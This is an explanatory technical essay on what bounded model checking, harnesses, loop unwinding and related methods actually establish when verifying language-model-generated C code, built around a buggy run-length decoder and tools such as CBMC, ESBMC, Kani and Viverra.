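# What bounded and partial verification of model-generated code establishes

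## What a verifier's "verified" claims

Software verification uses tools to show that a program has a stated property on every execution in a defined set. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that SV-COMP, the yearly competition for such tools, evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks.

Verifiers are now also used to check code that a language model wrote and no person has read closely. In *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a C program together with assertions about it, automatic checkers test the assertions, and the developer receives those that hold as comments headed "FACT". Each comment includes the limit up to which the fact holds. Many other labels don't include a limit, and a reader who sees "verified" will probably think the program works.

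A tool always checks a conditional statement, which says that a property holds for the executions covered if certain premises hold. This full statement is the *verification claim*. A *premise* is any condition the claim depends on, and the *property* is what the tool checks for every covered execution, such as that the program never accesses memory outside an array.

### The program

One small C function is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It undoes run-length encoding, a simple compression scheme that stores "aaabb" as "three a, two b". A language model asked for such a decoder might write this:

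```c
size_t expand(const uint8_t *in, size_t n,
              uint8_t *out, size_t cap)
{
    size_t o = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i + 1 < n; i += 2) {
        uint8_t count = in[i];
        uint8_t value = in[i + 1];
        for (uint8_t j = 0; j < count; j++)
            out[o++] = value;
    }
    return o;
}
```

The input `in` holds `n` bytes of count-value pairs, and `expand` writes each value to `out` `count` times. The argument `cap` gives the capacity of `out`, but the function never checks it.

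```c
uint8_t msg[8], buf[16];
size_t n = (size_t)recv(fd, msg, sizeof msg, 0);
size_t len = expand(msg, n, buf, sizeof buf);
```

The caller gets its message from `recv`, the system call that copies bytes from a network connection into a buffer. `recv` returns a signed number, and the caller casts it to `size_t`, C's unsigned type for sizes, before passing it as `n`. The message buffer holds 8 bytes and the output buffer holds 16.

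If the message is the single pair (17, x), the inner loop runs seventeen times and writes to `out[0]` through `out[16]`. The buffer ends at `out[15]`, so the last write lands one byte past it, on whatever the compiler put there. A full message of four pairs can write up to 4 × 255 = 1,020 bytes into the 16-byte buffer.

The omission is realistic. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in model-written systems code in which small byte-handling helpers omit bounds checks and work only because every existing caller happens to pass well-formed data. The caller of `expand` passes whatever the network delivers, which may be malformed.

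### How four methods reach a verdict

Testing runs the compiled program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Given the pairs (3, a) and (2, b), `expand` returns 5 and leaves "aaabb" in the buffer, so the test passes. The test uses the real processor and libraries, with nothing simplified, but it covers only one input. Testing all 2^64 possible 8-byte messages at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. This bug is easy to trigger, though, because 239 of the 256 possible counts in a single pair overflow the buffer. Random inputs would reveal it at once if the test checked for out-of-bounds writes. Without that check, a C program that writes one byte too far often keeps running. Hand-picked examples with short runs of repeated characters would miss the bug.

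*Bounded model checking* (BMC) replaces concrete inputs with unknowns. The checker copies each loop's body a fixed number of times, the *unwinding bound*, which leaves a program without loops. It then translates the result into one logical formula whose solutions are exactly the executions that break the property being checked. *What is loop unwinding?*, a help page for CBMC, the best-known bounded model checker for C, describes this as executing the program symbolically to get constraints for a solver.

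A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. A SAT solver, the basic kind, handles only true-or-false variables, so the checker turns each 64-bit number into 64 of these variables and each addition into the circuit that performs it. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires a solver to print one of three answers: "satisfiable" if it has found values that work, "unsatisfiable" if it has a proof that none exist, and "unknown" otherwise. Donaldson's lecture slides, *Bounded Model Checking for Software*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Four bits a, b, c, d start with b, c and d false. At each step, a becomes true and every other bit takes the old value of its left neighbour. The property to check is that d stays false. The formula for a violation within two steps is unsatisfiable, but if three steps are allowed, the solver finds a violation, because a true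 value needs three steps to travel from a to d.

For `expand` with a single pair, the seventeenth copy of the inner loop body adds the constraints that `count` exceeds 16 and that the write goes to index 16. The property requires an index below 16. A `count` of 17 satisfies the constraints but violates the property, and the solver's answer translates back into a *counterexample*, a concrete execution that violates the property and that a developer can replay.

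Abstract interpretation covers long executions but gives up exact values. The analyser keeps a rough description of each variable, such as an interval that must contain its value, and updates these descriptions through the program until they stop changing. In `expand`, the index `o` starts at 0 and grows in a loop with no limit that intervals can capture, so the analysis concludes only that `o` is 0 or more and raises an alarm at the write. If the test `o < cap` comes before the write and `cap` is 16, the interval there shrinks to 0 through 15 and the alarm goes away. The descriptions cover every real execution but usually some impossible ones too, which is why false alarms occur. For example, if a repaired `expand` added up all the counts beforehand and rejected any message whose total exceeded `cap`, the code would be safe, but the alarm would remain because plain intervals can't express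 that `o` never exceeds that total. Baier, Beyer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* that the tool can also raise false alarms when a C program calls functions whose code it doesn't have, because it over-approximates what they do.

*Deductive proof* covers executions of any length without copying out loops. Each function needs a *contract*: a precondition, which callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Each loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. For the outer loop of `expand`, a useful invariant is that `o` equals the sum of the counts read so far. The verifier shows that the invariant holds on entry, that one arbitrary iteration preserves it, and that together with the exit condition it implies the postcondition. This is ordinary induction, and a solver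 usually does the individual steps. If the contract says that `expand` never writes past `cap` for any message, the proof fails at the write because nothing there bounds `o`. If the precondition instead says that the counts add up to at most `cap`, the proof succeeds, and the fault is now in the caller, which never checks the message. The proof also doesn't establish specification fidelity, which is whether the contract captures what the user wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates this from acceptance by the verifier.

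Bounded model checking (BMC) takes more effort than testing and less than deductive proof. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, choose it for model-written code because it is more automatic than deductive proof and gives more assurance than testing. The bound also has a theoretical justification. Wu and colleagues note that whether an assertion holds on all executions up to a bound is decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer, but no such procedure exists in general when executions are unbounded.

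### The claim as a formula

Write H for the set of start states that the check admits, k for the unwinding bound, M for the assumed behaviour of outside code, and P for the property. The verification claim is then:

```
for every s in H, for every run r in Runs(s, k, M):  P(r)
```

A "verified" result claims that property P holds for every run within bound k, from every start state the harness admits, provided that outside code behaves as its model M says. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) write out the query that a bounded checker sends to its solver. The query is the negation of this claim, namely that some execution within the bounds and the environment model violates P. If the query is satisfiable, the solution is a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the claim is true.

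Results from the other methods can be stated in the same form. A test restricts H to one state and replaces M with the real system. Abstract interpretation and deductive proof remove the bound k.

H comes from the *proof harness*, a small program that sets up arbitrary inputs, restricts them by assumptions and calls the code under check. For CBMC a harness for `expand` could look like this:

```c
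void harness(void)
{
    uint8_t msg[8], buf[16];
    size_t n;
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= 8);
    expand(msg, n, buf, 16);
}
```

CBMC lets a variable without an initial value take any value of its type, so `msg` stands for all 2^64 messages. The fifth line is an *assumption*, so the checker examines only executions in which `n <= 8`. CBMC's quick-start guide warns that such assumptions "become part of the proof" and asks readers to pass them on to anyone who relies on the result. Its example is a 1,024-byte limit on network packets, which a developer may need just to make the problem small enough for the tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) makes the same point about harnesses that a language model writes. The analyser checks the harness, not the original program, so a no-bug result carries over only if every bug reachable in the program is also reachable in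 the harness.

With this harness, four iterations of the outer loop and 255 of the inner loop are enough to cover every admitted run. A smaller k leaves out some runs without warning unless there is an *unwinding assertion*, a check that fails when an admitted run would go past the bound.

M doesn't matter when checking `expand` alone, because `expand` calls no other functions. It matters once the check includes the caller, because the checker then needs a stand-in for `recv`, called a *stub*. Reasonable stubs can differ, and the difference can change the verdict. For example, the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* let verifiers assume that `malloc`, C's function for requesting memory, always succeeds. CBMC has assumed by default since version 6.0 that `malloc` may fail, according to the manual page reproduced in DOKK's *CBMC(1)*. A program that uses the returned pointer without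 checking whether it is null can therefore be correctly judged memory-safe under the competition's rules and unsafe under CBMC's defaults.

P can be weak or strong. CBMC's default checks are mostly for *runtime errors*, faults that the language defines regardless of the program's purpose, such as an access outside an array, a signed overflow, or a division by zero. *Functional correctness* is the much stronger property that the program computes what its specification requires on every permitted input. For `expand`, that would mean producing the right bytes in the right order and returning the right length. If H is empty, or no run ever reaches the check, the formula is true of any program, so the success is a *vacuous result*.

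These premises are common in practice. Kolyakov and colleagues collected 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani, its Rust counterpart. They found that 63% restrict the inputs, 54% set a loop bound and 31.2% replace some function with a model. People wrote most of the checks (the projects' histories show AI assistance for about 5%), so the figures describe the habits that model-written checks inherit, but may not hold for those checks themselves.

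A tool's report of success shows that the formula is true only if the tool is *sound* for the property, meaning that it never reports success when a violation exists under the stated premises. Soundness is a further premise that the formula does not include. It requires both the translation from C into logic and the solver to be correct. The tool must also assume the right machine. CPAchecker, for example, assumes a 32-bit Linux platform unless the user asks for 64 bits, and this choice changes the size of `size_t`. Unsound verdicts are uncommon but do happen. When Sun and colleagues ran the established checker ESBMC on 29 Linux driver programs, each with an error that some execution reaches, it declared one of them safe.

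### Success, counterexample, unknown

A checker can establish the claim, refute it with a counterexample, or reach no conclusion. CPAchecker calls these results TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN, and the competition counts crashes, timeouts and exhausted memory as UNKNOWN. A counterexample doesn't always show a fault in the program. If a stub allows something that the real function never does, the failing run may be impossible in practice.

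When a solver times out, part of the search is unfinished and may contain a violation, so a timeout shouldn't count as even a weak pass. On its own, CBMC found the error in 10 of the same 29 faulty driver programs and returned unknown on the other 19. A script that labels code "verified" whenever no counterexample comes back would have passed those 19. When Sun and colleagues had language-model agents split up and configure the work, the same CBMC found eight more of the errors.

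An unknown result isn't evidence of a bug either. On 20 correct programs from an Amazon library, CBMC proved 18 and ran out of capacity on 2. Unknown results are rarer in ordinary use than on the drivers. Of the 2,005 open-source checks, 54 hit the time or memory limit that Kolyakov and colleagues set.

The competition awards no points for an unknown and 2 for a correct TRUE, and deducts 32 for a wrong TRUE, so a tool that guessed "safe" at every timeout would need sixteen right guesses to offset one wrong one. Viverra excludes assertions that time out from its list of facts. Sun and colleagues also classify a success as inconclusive when the tool had no conditions to check.

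This care doesn't help when a success is genuine but rests on the wrong premises. `expand`, or a repaired version of it, can be verified by four different checks. The first unrolls the loops too few times to reach the overflowing write. The second uses a harness that never supplies a large enough count. The third checks the repaired code but assumes that `recv` never fails. The fourth checks only for runtime errors, so it can pass a repair that stays inside the buffer but returns the wrong bytes. In each case the tool is sound and the claim is true. The next four sections show how, beginning with the loops.

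## Which executions an unwinding bound leaves out

A loop can run any number of times, but a bounded checker translates the program into a formula of fixed length, which includes only the iterations up to the unwinding bound. Some executions need more iterations, and what "verified" means depends on how the checker handles those executions.

### From a loop to a formula

With three copies of its body, the inner loop of `expand` becomes:

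```c
uint8_t j = 0;
if (j < count) {
    out[o++] = value;  j++;
    if (j < count) {
        out[o++] = value;  j++;
        if (j < count) {
            out[o++] = value;  j++;
            /* the loop may not be finished here */
        }
    }
}
```

The nested `if`s let a run leave early, so a count of 2 executes two copies and skips the third. The checker then turns the assignments into equations, with a new name for a variable each time its value changes. If the message holds a single pair, `o` and `j` both start at 0 and the three writes go to indices 0, 1 and 2. Let g1, g2 and g3 be the conditions under which the three copies run. An overflow of the 16-byte buffer is then:

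```
g1 = (0 < count)
g2 = g1 and (1 < count)
g3 = g2 and (2 < count)

overflow = (g1 and 0 >= 16) or (g2 and 1 >= 16) or (g3 and 2 >= 16)
```

In the formula, `count` can only be 0, 1 or 2, all below 16, so `overflow` is never true. The solver can't find the overflowing write to index 16 because the formula doesn't include it.

### After the last copy

When a message has a count of 17, execution reaches the comment in the code above with fourteen iterations left. The checker needs a rule for such runs.

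One rule is to assume that the loop has finished. DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm*, a page of lecture notes, shows this as one more `if` after the last copy of the loop body, with `assume(false)` inside it. No run can satisfy that assumption, so the checker discards every run that gets there. In the formula this is the extra constraint `not (g3 and 3 < count)`, which leaves only the counts from 0 to 3. The check succeeds, and the verdict does not show that the other 252 counts were left out. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, bounded checking without a further safeguard "only refutes, and does not prove".

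The safeguard is an unwinding assertion. It puts `assert(!(j < count))` in the same place, so `g3 and 3 < count` now counts as a violation. The solver can satisfy it with a count of 4, and the check fails. This counterexample shows that three copies don't cover every admitted run. It doesn't show a bug in `expand`, since the message (4, x) writes four bytes and they fit.

CBMC also has an option, `--partial-loops`, that lets a run continue past the loop as if the loop had finished. With three copies and a count of 17, `expand` would then return 3, which the real function never does for that message. The option can expose errors in the code after a long loop, but some of the runs it reports are impossible.

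The assumption can hide failures after the loop as well as in its remaining iterations. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of CBMC's documentation, gives an example in which `assert(0)` follows a loop that runs 10,000 times. The assertion fails on every run, but with a small bound the formula includes no run that reaches it. A check without unwinding assertions therefore finds nothing wrong, and any other assertion after the loop would also pass vacuously.

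### `expand` with three iterations per loop

Suppose a developer runs the harness from the first section, allows three iterations of each loop and turns unwinding assertions off. The outer loop then reads at most three pairs and the inner loop writes at most three bytes for each, so at most nine bytes go into the 16-byte buffer. The checker finds no overflow and reports success, even though the two-byte message (17, x) overflows the buffer.

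The claim is true for the runs the check covers, but these are few. Among messages with one pair, the check covers 4 of the 256 possible counts. Among messages with three pairs, it covers only those whose counts are all 3 or less, which is one in 262,144. It covers no full 8-byte message, because such a message has four pairs and needs a fourth iteration of the outer loop. With unwinding assertions on, the same check fails at both loops.

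CBMC's tutorial *Loop unwinding* gives a similar pair of results for a program that sets every element of an array of unknown length to zero and then asserts that each element is zero. A run with `--unwind 11` reports success. Adding `--unwinding-assertions` makes the run fail because the array can have more elements than the bound allows, even though the program has no error.

### Defaults and counting

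Since version 6.0, CBMC has generated unwinding assertions unless the user turns them off, according to Debian's copy of the CBMC manual page. The tutorial's first command should therefore now fail too. Older versions did not generate the assertions by default, so interpreting a success from one of them requires checking the command line to see whether they were enabled. The CProver manual lists both `--partial-loops` and a bound without unwinding assertions among the options that trigger a warning.

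ESBMC also inserts unwinding assertions, and its *Usage* says that soundness requires them. According to ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms*, the incremental falsification mode tries one bound after another, up to 50 by default, and replaces the unwinding assertions with assumptions. That mode is for finding bugs, so a run without a counterexample doesn't prove the program correct. Incremental BMC searches in the same way but also checks at each bound whether every loop has finished, and reports the program correct only if they all have. If a repair of `expand` only puts `if (o < cap)` in front of the write, the inner loop can still run 255 times, so incremental BMC would reach the default limit of 50 without a proof.

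Kani sets no unwinding bound by default, so a check may never end. Kani's *Getting started* gives the example of a function that should clear the start of a buffer but runs one iteration too many. With a deliberately low bound of 1, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani reports the other 66 checks as "undetermined". With a bound of 11, the unwinding assertion passes and Kani reports the real error.

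| | CBMC 6 | ESBMC | Kani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound if the user sets none | none: it detects the limit where it can, and otherwise unrolls until resources run out | 50 in the incremental modes; the usage guide gives none for the plain mode | none |
| Run goes past the bound | unwinding assertion fails | unwinding assertion fails; falsification mode drops the run | unwinding assertion fails, other checks become undetermined |
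| Setting for ten full iterations | 11 | 11, judging by its example | 11, sometimes 12 or 13 |

How the unwinding bound counts iterations is a common source of mistakes. CBMC's `--unwind` value counts tests of the loop condition, and a loop that runs ten times tests its condition eleven times. The CProver manual gives this rule but also, inconsistently, illustrates a bound of five with five copies of the loop body. ESBMC's documentation doesn't state a rule, but in its example `--unwind 3` allows two iterations before the unwinding assertion fails. In Kani, the bound needs to be one more than the number of iterations, and sometimes two or three more when the loop contains `break` or `continue`.

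When unwinding assertions are on, an unwinding bound that is one too low makes the check fail and the user raises the bound, but when they are off, the low bound can hide the bug. For example, if `expand` gets only single-pair messages and the developer sets the inner loop's bound to 17, CBMC unrolls 16 iterations. These fill the 16-byte buffer exactly, so the check passes and misses the overflow.

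A project can also set a low bound on purpose. According to CBMC's help page, the CBMC starter kit uses a default of 1, and Kani's tutorial suggests the same default for developers who want every check to finish. A bound of 1 allows no complete loop iteration, so the developer must choose a bound for every loop that runs at all if unwinding assertions are on. Without those assertions, the verifier discards every run that enters a loop.

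### What a larger bound costs

The remedy is to set bounds large enough for every admitted run. For messages of up to 8 bytes, `expand` needs four outer and 255 inner iterations, so bounds of 5 and 256 are enough. The formula then contains 4 × 255 = 1,020 copies of the write. With one bound of 256 for all loops, it can contain as many as 255 × 255 = 65,025. Kani's *Working with CBMC* says that using the highest bound for every loop is normally harmless except for the extra solving time, and shows how to set each loop's bound separately when that time matters.

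Published timings suggest that verification time depends at least as much on the program as on the bound. Kani's tutorial reports 3.8 seconds for the buffer-clearing function with a buffer of 100 elements, but adds that some proofs scale badly even to five iterations. Another example in the tutorial, an inventory stored in a map, probably takes a couple of minutes when the map starts with up to two entries. These are single timings by the tool's developers, so they give only a rough idea of verification time and don't show how it grows with the bound.

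Wu and colleagues tested Viverra, a system that attaches "FACT" comments to model-written code, on 17 programs, using the same bound of 5 for each. Verification took 2.4 seconds for a program that shifts letters and 2,077.6 seconds for a 4 × 4 sudoku game. The sudoku program has more assertions, 49 against 19, but the average time per assertion was also higher, at 42 seconds against about 0.1. Some of the sudoku assertions relate every row, column and subgrid at once, and those timed out.

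### Small inputs and long runs

The usual defence of small bounds is the *small-scope argument* that most bugs show up on some small input, so checking all small inputs will find most bugs. Kani's tutorial similarly advises that large numbers of iterations are often not worth checking, unless the code needs very high assurance or there is reason to expect new kinds of failure at larger sizes.

This is right for many array errors. The buffer-clearing function goes one element too far whatever the buffer's length, so with a one-element buffer the error would appear on the second iteration. A smaller buffer would also expose the bug in `expand`, because three iterations per loop allow nine writes, enough to overflow any buffer of up to eight bytes. The developer misses the bug because the bound shortened the runs but the buffer stayed at 16 bytes.

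The flaw in the argument is that a small input can produce a long run. The shortest message that breaks `expand` has two bytes and needs 17 iterations of the inner loop. An 8-byte message with counts of 5, 4, 4 and 4 also writes 17 bytes but needs at most five iterations per count, so the check can find it at a lower limit. If the developer raises the limit from three iterations per loop to four, the longest run within the limit writes exactly 16 bytes and the check still passes. At a limit of five, the check finds the overflow. If the buffer held 1,000 bytes and messages were still 8 bytes long, an overflow would require at least one count of 251 or more, so the check would need a limit of 251.

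An unwinding bound can leave out executions whenever a value in the input controls how long a loop runs, as with run lengths, length fields and retry counters. ESBMC's usage guide has a loop that counts an unsigned integer down to zero, and in the counterexample the integer starts at 3,170,305. The program in *Detecting deep bugs with CBMC* (Martin, 2021), a forum post, consists of a counter that may go up by one in each iteration and an assertion that it never equals 1,000, so no run shorter than a thousand iterations can violate the assertion. Parsers are also difficult because, according to Kani's tutorial, they often need inputs of more than 10 to 20 characters before they misbehave.

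I therefore expect small bounds to work well where the sizes of arrays and data structures can shrink together, and poorly where a number in the input determines how many times a loop runs.

 The next section gives the share of known defects that needed larger bounds.

### When a bounded result covers every run

If all unwinding assertions pass, no run that the harness admits goes past the bound, so the bounded result is complete for that harness. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) describes the guarantee as unconditional in that case and as holding only up to the bound otherwise. Its example of a program that suits this method is ML-KEM, an encryption standard whose loops always run over 256 coefficients. CBMC often finds such loop limits automatically, even if the loop may stop early. For `expand`, the settings of 5 and 256 are enough, so if a repaired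 version passes with those settings and unwinding assertions on, the result covers every message of up to 8 bytes.

Even when a loop has no fixed limit, checking a small number of steps can be enough to show that a property always holds. A *completeness threshold* is a number k such that, if no run violates the property within k steps, no run violates it at all. In Donaldson's four-bit example from the first section, every reachable state can be reached within three steps, so three is a completeness threshold for any property of a single state.

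For an array example, take an array `a` with `n` elements, where `n` can be any positive number and `c` is a constant in the code:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i + c] = 0;
```

If `c` is 0, every write is in bounds. If `c` is 1 or more, the last iteration writes to index n − 1 + c, which is past the end for every `n`. The loop is therefore safe for all lengths exactly when it is safe for an array of one element, so checking a single iteration is enough to prove it safe. This reasoning depends on the loop treating all positions alike. If someone adds a line that behaves differently when `i` is 40, a one-iteration check does not cover that behavior. A threshold therefore needs its own proof, and a change to the code can invalidate that proof.

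*k-induction* gets past the bound by adding a second check. For a property P and a number k, the two checks are:

```
base case:       P holds in the first k iterations, from every admitted start
inductive step:  if P holds in any k consecutive iterations, starting from
                 any state at all, then P holds in the next iteration
```

If both pass, P holds in every iteration. Suppose that `a` and `b` start as 1 and 2 and swap values in each iteration, and P says that `a` is never 0. With k = 1 the step fails, because the checker may start from `a` = 1 and `b` = 0, and the swap then makes `a` zero. The program never reaches that state, but P alone doesn't rule it out. With k = 2 the step succeeds, because if `a` is nonzero in two consecutive iterations, both values are nonzero, so `a` is nonzero in the third.

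ESBMC starts at k = 1 and raises k until it finds a bug, completes a proof or runs out of time or memory. It also tests the forward condition, which is whether all loops finish within k iterations. A proof needs the base case and either the forward condition or the inductive step.

The step often fails on correct code. For example, a repaired `expand` might add up all the counts first and reject any message whose total exceeds `cap`. The checker can still start the step just after a write to index 15 with more bytes left to write, so the next write overflows. The real program never reaches that state, but excluding it requires a loop invariant stating that `o` plus the number of bytes left to write is at most `cap`.

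A checker given a loop invariant doesn't need to unroll the loop. Kani's documentation gives the example of a loop that subtracts one from a 64-bit number `x`, initially at least 1, until it reaches 1. Unrolling this loop would take up to about 2^64 copies of its body. With the invariant `x >= 1`, the checker only has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each decrement preserves it because the loop runs only while `x > 1`, and that `x` must equal 1 when the loop ends. ESBMC's *Loop Invariants* describes a similar feature, which by default combines the user's invariant with k-induction.

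Finding the invariant is usually the hard part, and a language model can help because the checker tests whatever it proposes. A false invariant fails on loop entry or after an iteration. If the invariant is true but too weak to imply the property, such as `o >= 0`, the proof fails, so neither mistake produces a false success. Wu and colleagues mention Lemur, a 2024 system that already combined language models with automatic verifiers in this way. ESBMC's developers now advertise model-assisted invariants for loops that are too long to unroll, but their description doesn't include a success rate.

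The protection against a false invariant disappears if the program includes the invariant as an assumption. In one example in ESBMC's usage guide, a comment states the loop invariant and the loop body assumes it in three `__VERIFIER_assume` lines. That invariant is true, so assuming it does no harm. Assuming a false one would remove the runs that contradict it, and the check could pass because of the model's mistake.

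### Viverra's bounded facts

Wu and colleagues define Viverra's guarantee in terms of a *k-bounded execution*, one in which no loop jumps back to its start more than k times. An assertion is a *k-bounded invariant* if it is true at its line in every such execution. Each assertion gets one of four statuses:

- VERIFIED: the assertion is a k-bounded invariant of the program.
- C-VERIFIED: it is a k-bounded invariant if certain other assertions hold.
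- FALSIFIED: the checker found a counterexample within the bound, even with those other assertions assumed.
- UNKNOWN: the check timed out.

Viverra first checks each assertion alone. If that fails, it tries again, assuming all earlier assertions hold, then traces the dependencies back to any assertions it could not verify. If there are none, the result is not conditional on unverified assertions.

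An assertion in `expand` can be C-VERIFIED and still fail when the code runs. Suppose one assertion before the loops requires the counts to add up to at most 16, and another at the end requires `o` to be at most 16. A message with a count of 17 violates both. But once the checker assumes the first assertion, the second holds in every remaining run and becomes C-VERIFIED. The comment lists the first assertion as the condition, and a developer has to notice that nothing enforces it. If an assumed assertion is false in every run, no runs remain and the result is vacuous.

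Before the check behind the VERIFIED label, the language model rewrites the program so that no loop runs more than k times, usually by reducing constants such as the maximum array size. The checkers examine this reduced program, but the facts appear as comments in the original. The paper's soundness theorems also apply to the reduced program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can hold there and fail in the code the user receives.

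The experiments used k = 5, so the verified version of the sorting task could read at most five numbers, although the task allowed up to 100. Another task asked for an endless simulation of Conway's Game of Life on a grid of up to 50 × 50 cells, and all 17 of its assertions passed in a version that stops after a few steps. For `expand`, the outcome would depend on which constants the model reduced. With four pairs and counts of up to 5, the check finds the overflow. If the model also shortened the message to three pairs and left the buffer at 16 bytes, the longest run would write 15 bytes. The check would then miss the overflow, and the comment would include as a fact that the writes stay in bounds.

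GPT-5.1 wrote the programs and assertions for the 17 tasks. Viverra ran CBMC in two configurations and ESBMC in one, gave each 60 seconds per assertion, and accepted the first definite answer. This saves time, but a wrong answer from any of the three can produce a wrong label.

The results by task add up to 514 assertions, of which 474 (92%) were VERIFIED, 5 were C-VERIFIED and 35 were neither. (The paper prints an average of 1.3 unverified assertions per task, but its rows give 2.1.) Fourteen of the 35 came from a program that adds numbers in different bases. Wu and colleagues examined these and found no bug in the program's logic; the verifier had modelled some operators too loosely and produced impossible counterexamples. The 92% is the share of assertions that hold in the reduced programs. The experiment didn't measure how many of those also hold in the original programs, which would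 be more useful to someone relying on the comments.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the facts help people understand code. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions, each about one verified assertion, and gave them to crowdworkers with some background in information technology. One group saw the plain program and the other saw it with "FACT" comments. At least 20 people answered each version of each question, for 400 completed tasks. The group with comments was more accurate on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints the vertices of a graph component, accuracy was 40% without comments and 100% with them, although the group with comments took longer (96 seconds against 82).

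The study's design favours the comments, because every question concerned something that a comment stated. The study shows that people can find and use the facts, but it doesn't test whether they understand the bound, and they may not have seen it. The method is meant to tag each fact with its bound, k, but the translation prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't include this instruction, and the account of the study mentions only plain "FACT" comments. A better test would ask participants what the program does with an array of 100 elements when the fact was checked for five.

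## Which inputs and calls a proof harness covers

Unwinding assertions give no warning about runs that the harness leaves out, and those may be the ones that fail.

### The parts of a harness

Besides the inputs, a harness can set up other state that the function reads, and it can check the result after the call. *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2025) divides a harness into three stages: set up the preconditions, call the code, and check the postconditions. Developers often call a harness, together with its bounds and stubs, a *unit proof*, because it isolates a small piece of code as a unit test does. In the open-source checks that Kolyakov and colleagues collected, the median harness has seven lines and one precondition.

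*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) gives two requirements for a good harness. First, it should admit every input, program state and behaviour of called code that can occur in the real system. A harness that leaves any out is incomplete and can hide a bug. Second, it should admit few enough impossible ones that the checker can either prove the property or find a counterexample that could really happen. Otherwise, the checker reports errors that can't occur.

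### Assuming that every count is at most 4

Suppose a developer adds one restriction to the harness for `expand`:

```c
void harness(void)
{
    uint8_t msg[8], buf[16];
    size_t n;
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= 8);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < 8; i += 2)
        __CPROVER_assume(msg[i] <= 4);
    expand(msg, n, buf, 16);
}
```

The longest run the harness allows reads four pairs and writes four bytes for each, which fills the 16-byte buffer exactly, through `buf[15]`. No loop runs more than four times, so a bound of 5 is enough and the unwinding assertions pass. CBMC reports success, although the message (17, x) still overflows the buffer.

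The claim is true for every admitted message, but the harness admits only 5 of the 256 possible values for each count. About one full message in 6.9 million meets the restriction. A low unwinding bound alone would have made the check fail, but the assumption excludes the long runs, so the unwinding assertions pass. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Kani harness may use assumptions to restrict the size of inputs so that these assertions pass, and that the proof then holds only for that range.

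A developer can limit counts to 4 without meaning to hide anything. With a limit of 5, four pairs write 20 bytes and the check fails. Someone who blames the failure on unrealistic inputs and lowers the limit until the check passes will stop at 4. The restriction would be legitimate if the caller of `expand` rejected larger counts, but the caller passes on whatever the network delivers.

### Sizes, state and call order

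Fixed buffer sizes can hide errors even when the length varies. Suppose a model writes the outer loop's condition as `i < n` instead of `i + 1 < n`. For a 7-byte message, the last iteration reads `in[7]`, one byte past the end. The harness allows `n = 7` but doesn't report the error, because `msg` always has 8 bytes, so `in[7]` exists. A harness that allocates exactly `n` bytes would find the error.

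Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Unit Proofs Work?* that the harnesses for FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, treat sizes inconsistently. Some let the packet length vary up to a limit, but others fix it and so can miss errors that only shorter packets trigger. Tafese and colleagues' harness for TinyVec, a Rust vector library, fixes the capacity at four elements. Adding an element probably works the same way at other capacities, but the proof doesn't cover them.

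Global variables cause a similar problem. C sets them to zero when a program starts, and a harness that leaves them alone checks the function only from that state. For example, a version of `expand` for messages that arrive in parts might keep the next write position in a global variable `pos`. It rejects a part if the counts in it add up to more than `cap`, when it should compare them with `cap - pos`. A harness with a single call passes because one call from `pos = 0` is always safe, but two parts that expand to ten bytes each overflow the 16-byte buffer.

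Calling the function twice in the harness would expose this bug, but not one that needs three calls or a reset between two calls. The harness can instead give `pos` an arbitrary starting value, which stands for any history of earlier calls. Shanmuganathan and colleagues do this in their introductory example, where the harness gives two global counters arbitrary values before it calls the function.

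Many functions have no harness. The projects in Kolyakov and colleagues' study contain between 35 and 12,570 functions each, but no project's checks run code in more than 264 functions. Coverage falls steeply as projects grow (rank correlation −0.85). The 99 checks in FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a network library, run code in 42% of its functions. A large project can therefore pass all its checks while most of its code goes unchecked.

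### Harnesses that admit too much

If the harness gives `pos` an arbitrary value, the checker may instead report an overflow that can't happen. It may start from `pos = 1000`, for example, even if the rest of the program never lets `pos` exceed 16. The developer then has to add an assumption to rule out such values. Assuming `pos <= cap` removes the false alarm and still lets the checker find the real bug, provided that all other code that changes `pos` keeps it within that limit. Assuming `pos == 0` also removes the false alarm, but it makes the checker miss the real bug.

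False alarms of this kind are common with permissive harnesses. Cook and colleagues give the example of Rust's `Duration` type, whose nanosecond field must stay below one billion. The field's type can hold larger numbers, so a harness that tries every value of the type can produce failures that no correct caller would cause. In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026) describe a system for C that uses a language model to help write harnesses and begins with nearly unrestricted inputs. At that stage, an average of 413 of 580 properties held. After the system added assumptions, 532 of 539 held. Some of the early failures were real bugs, so the rise is an improvement only if the added assumptions are true of the actual callers. The next section describes how the system checks them.

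Some tools let users drop failing runs without writing an assumption. A Rust program stops with a *panic* when it detects an error such as an index out of range. Kani normally treats a panic as a failure, and Tafese and colleagues point out that users may need very strong preconditions to rule panics out. Their checker, SeaBMC, has a mode in which a panicking run ends without an error. On 24 harnesses this mode was 2.4 times faster on average, although one harness that timed out in the stricter mode skews the figure. The mode suits programs that panic on purpose to reject bad input, but it would conceal crashes in other programs.

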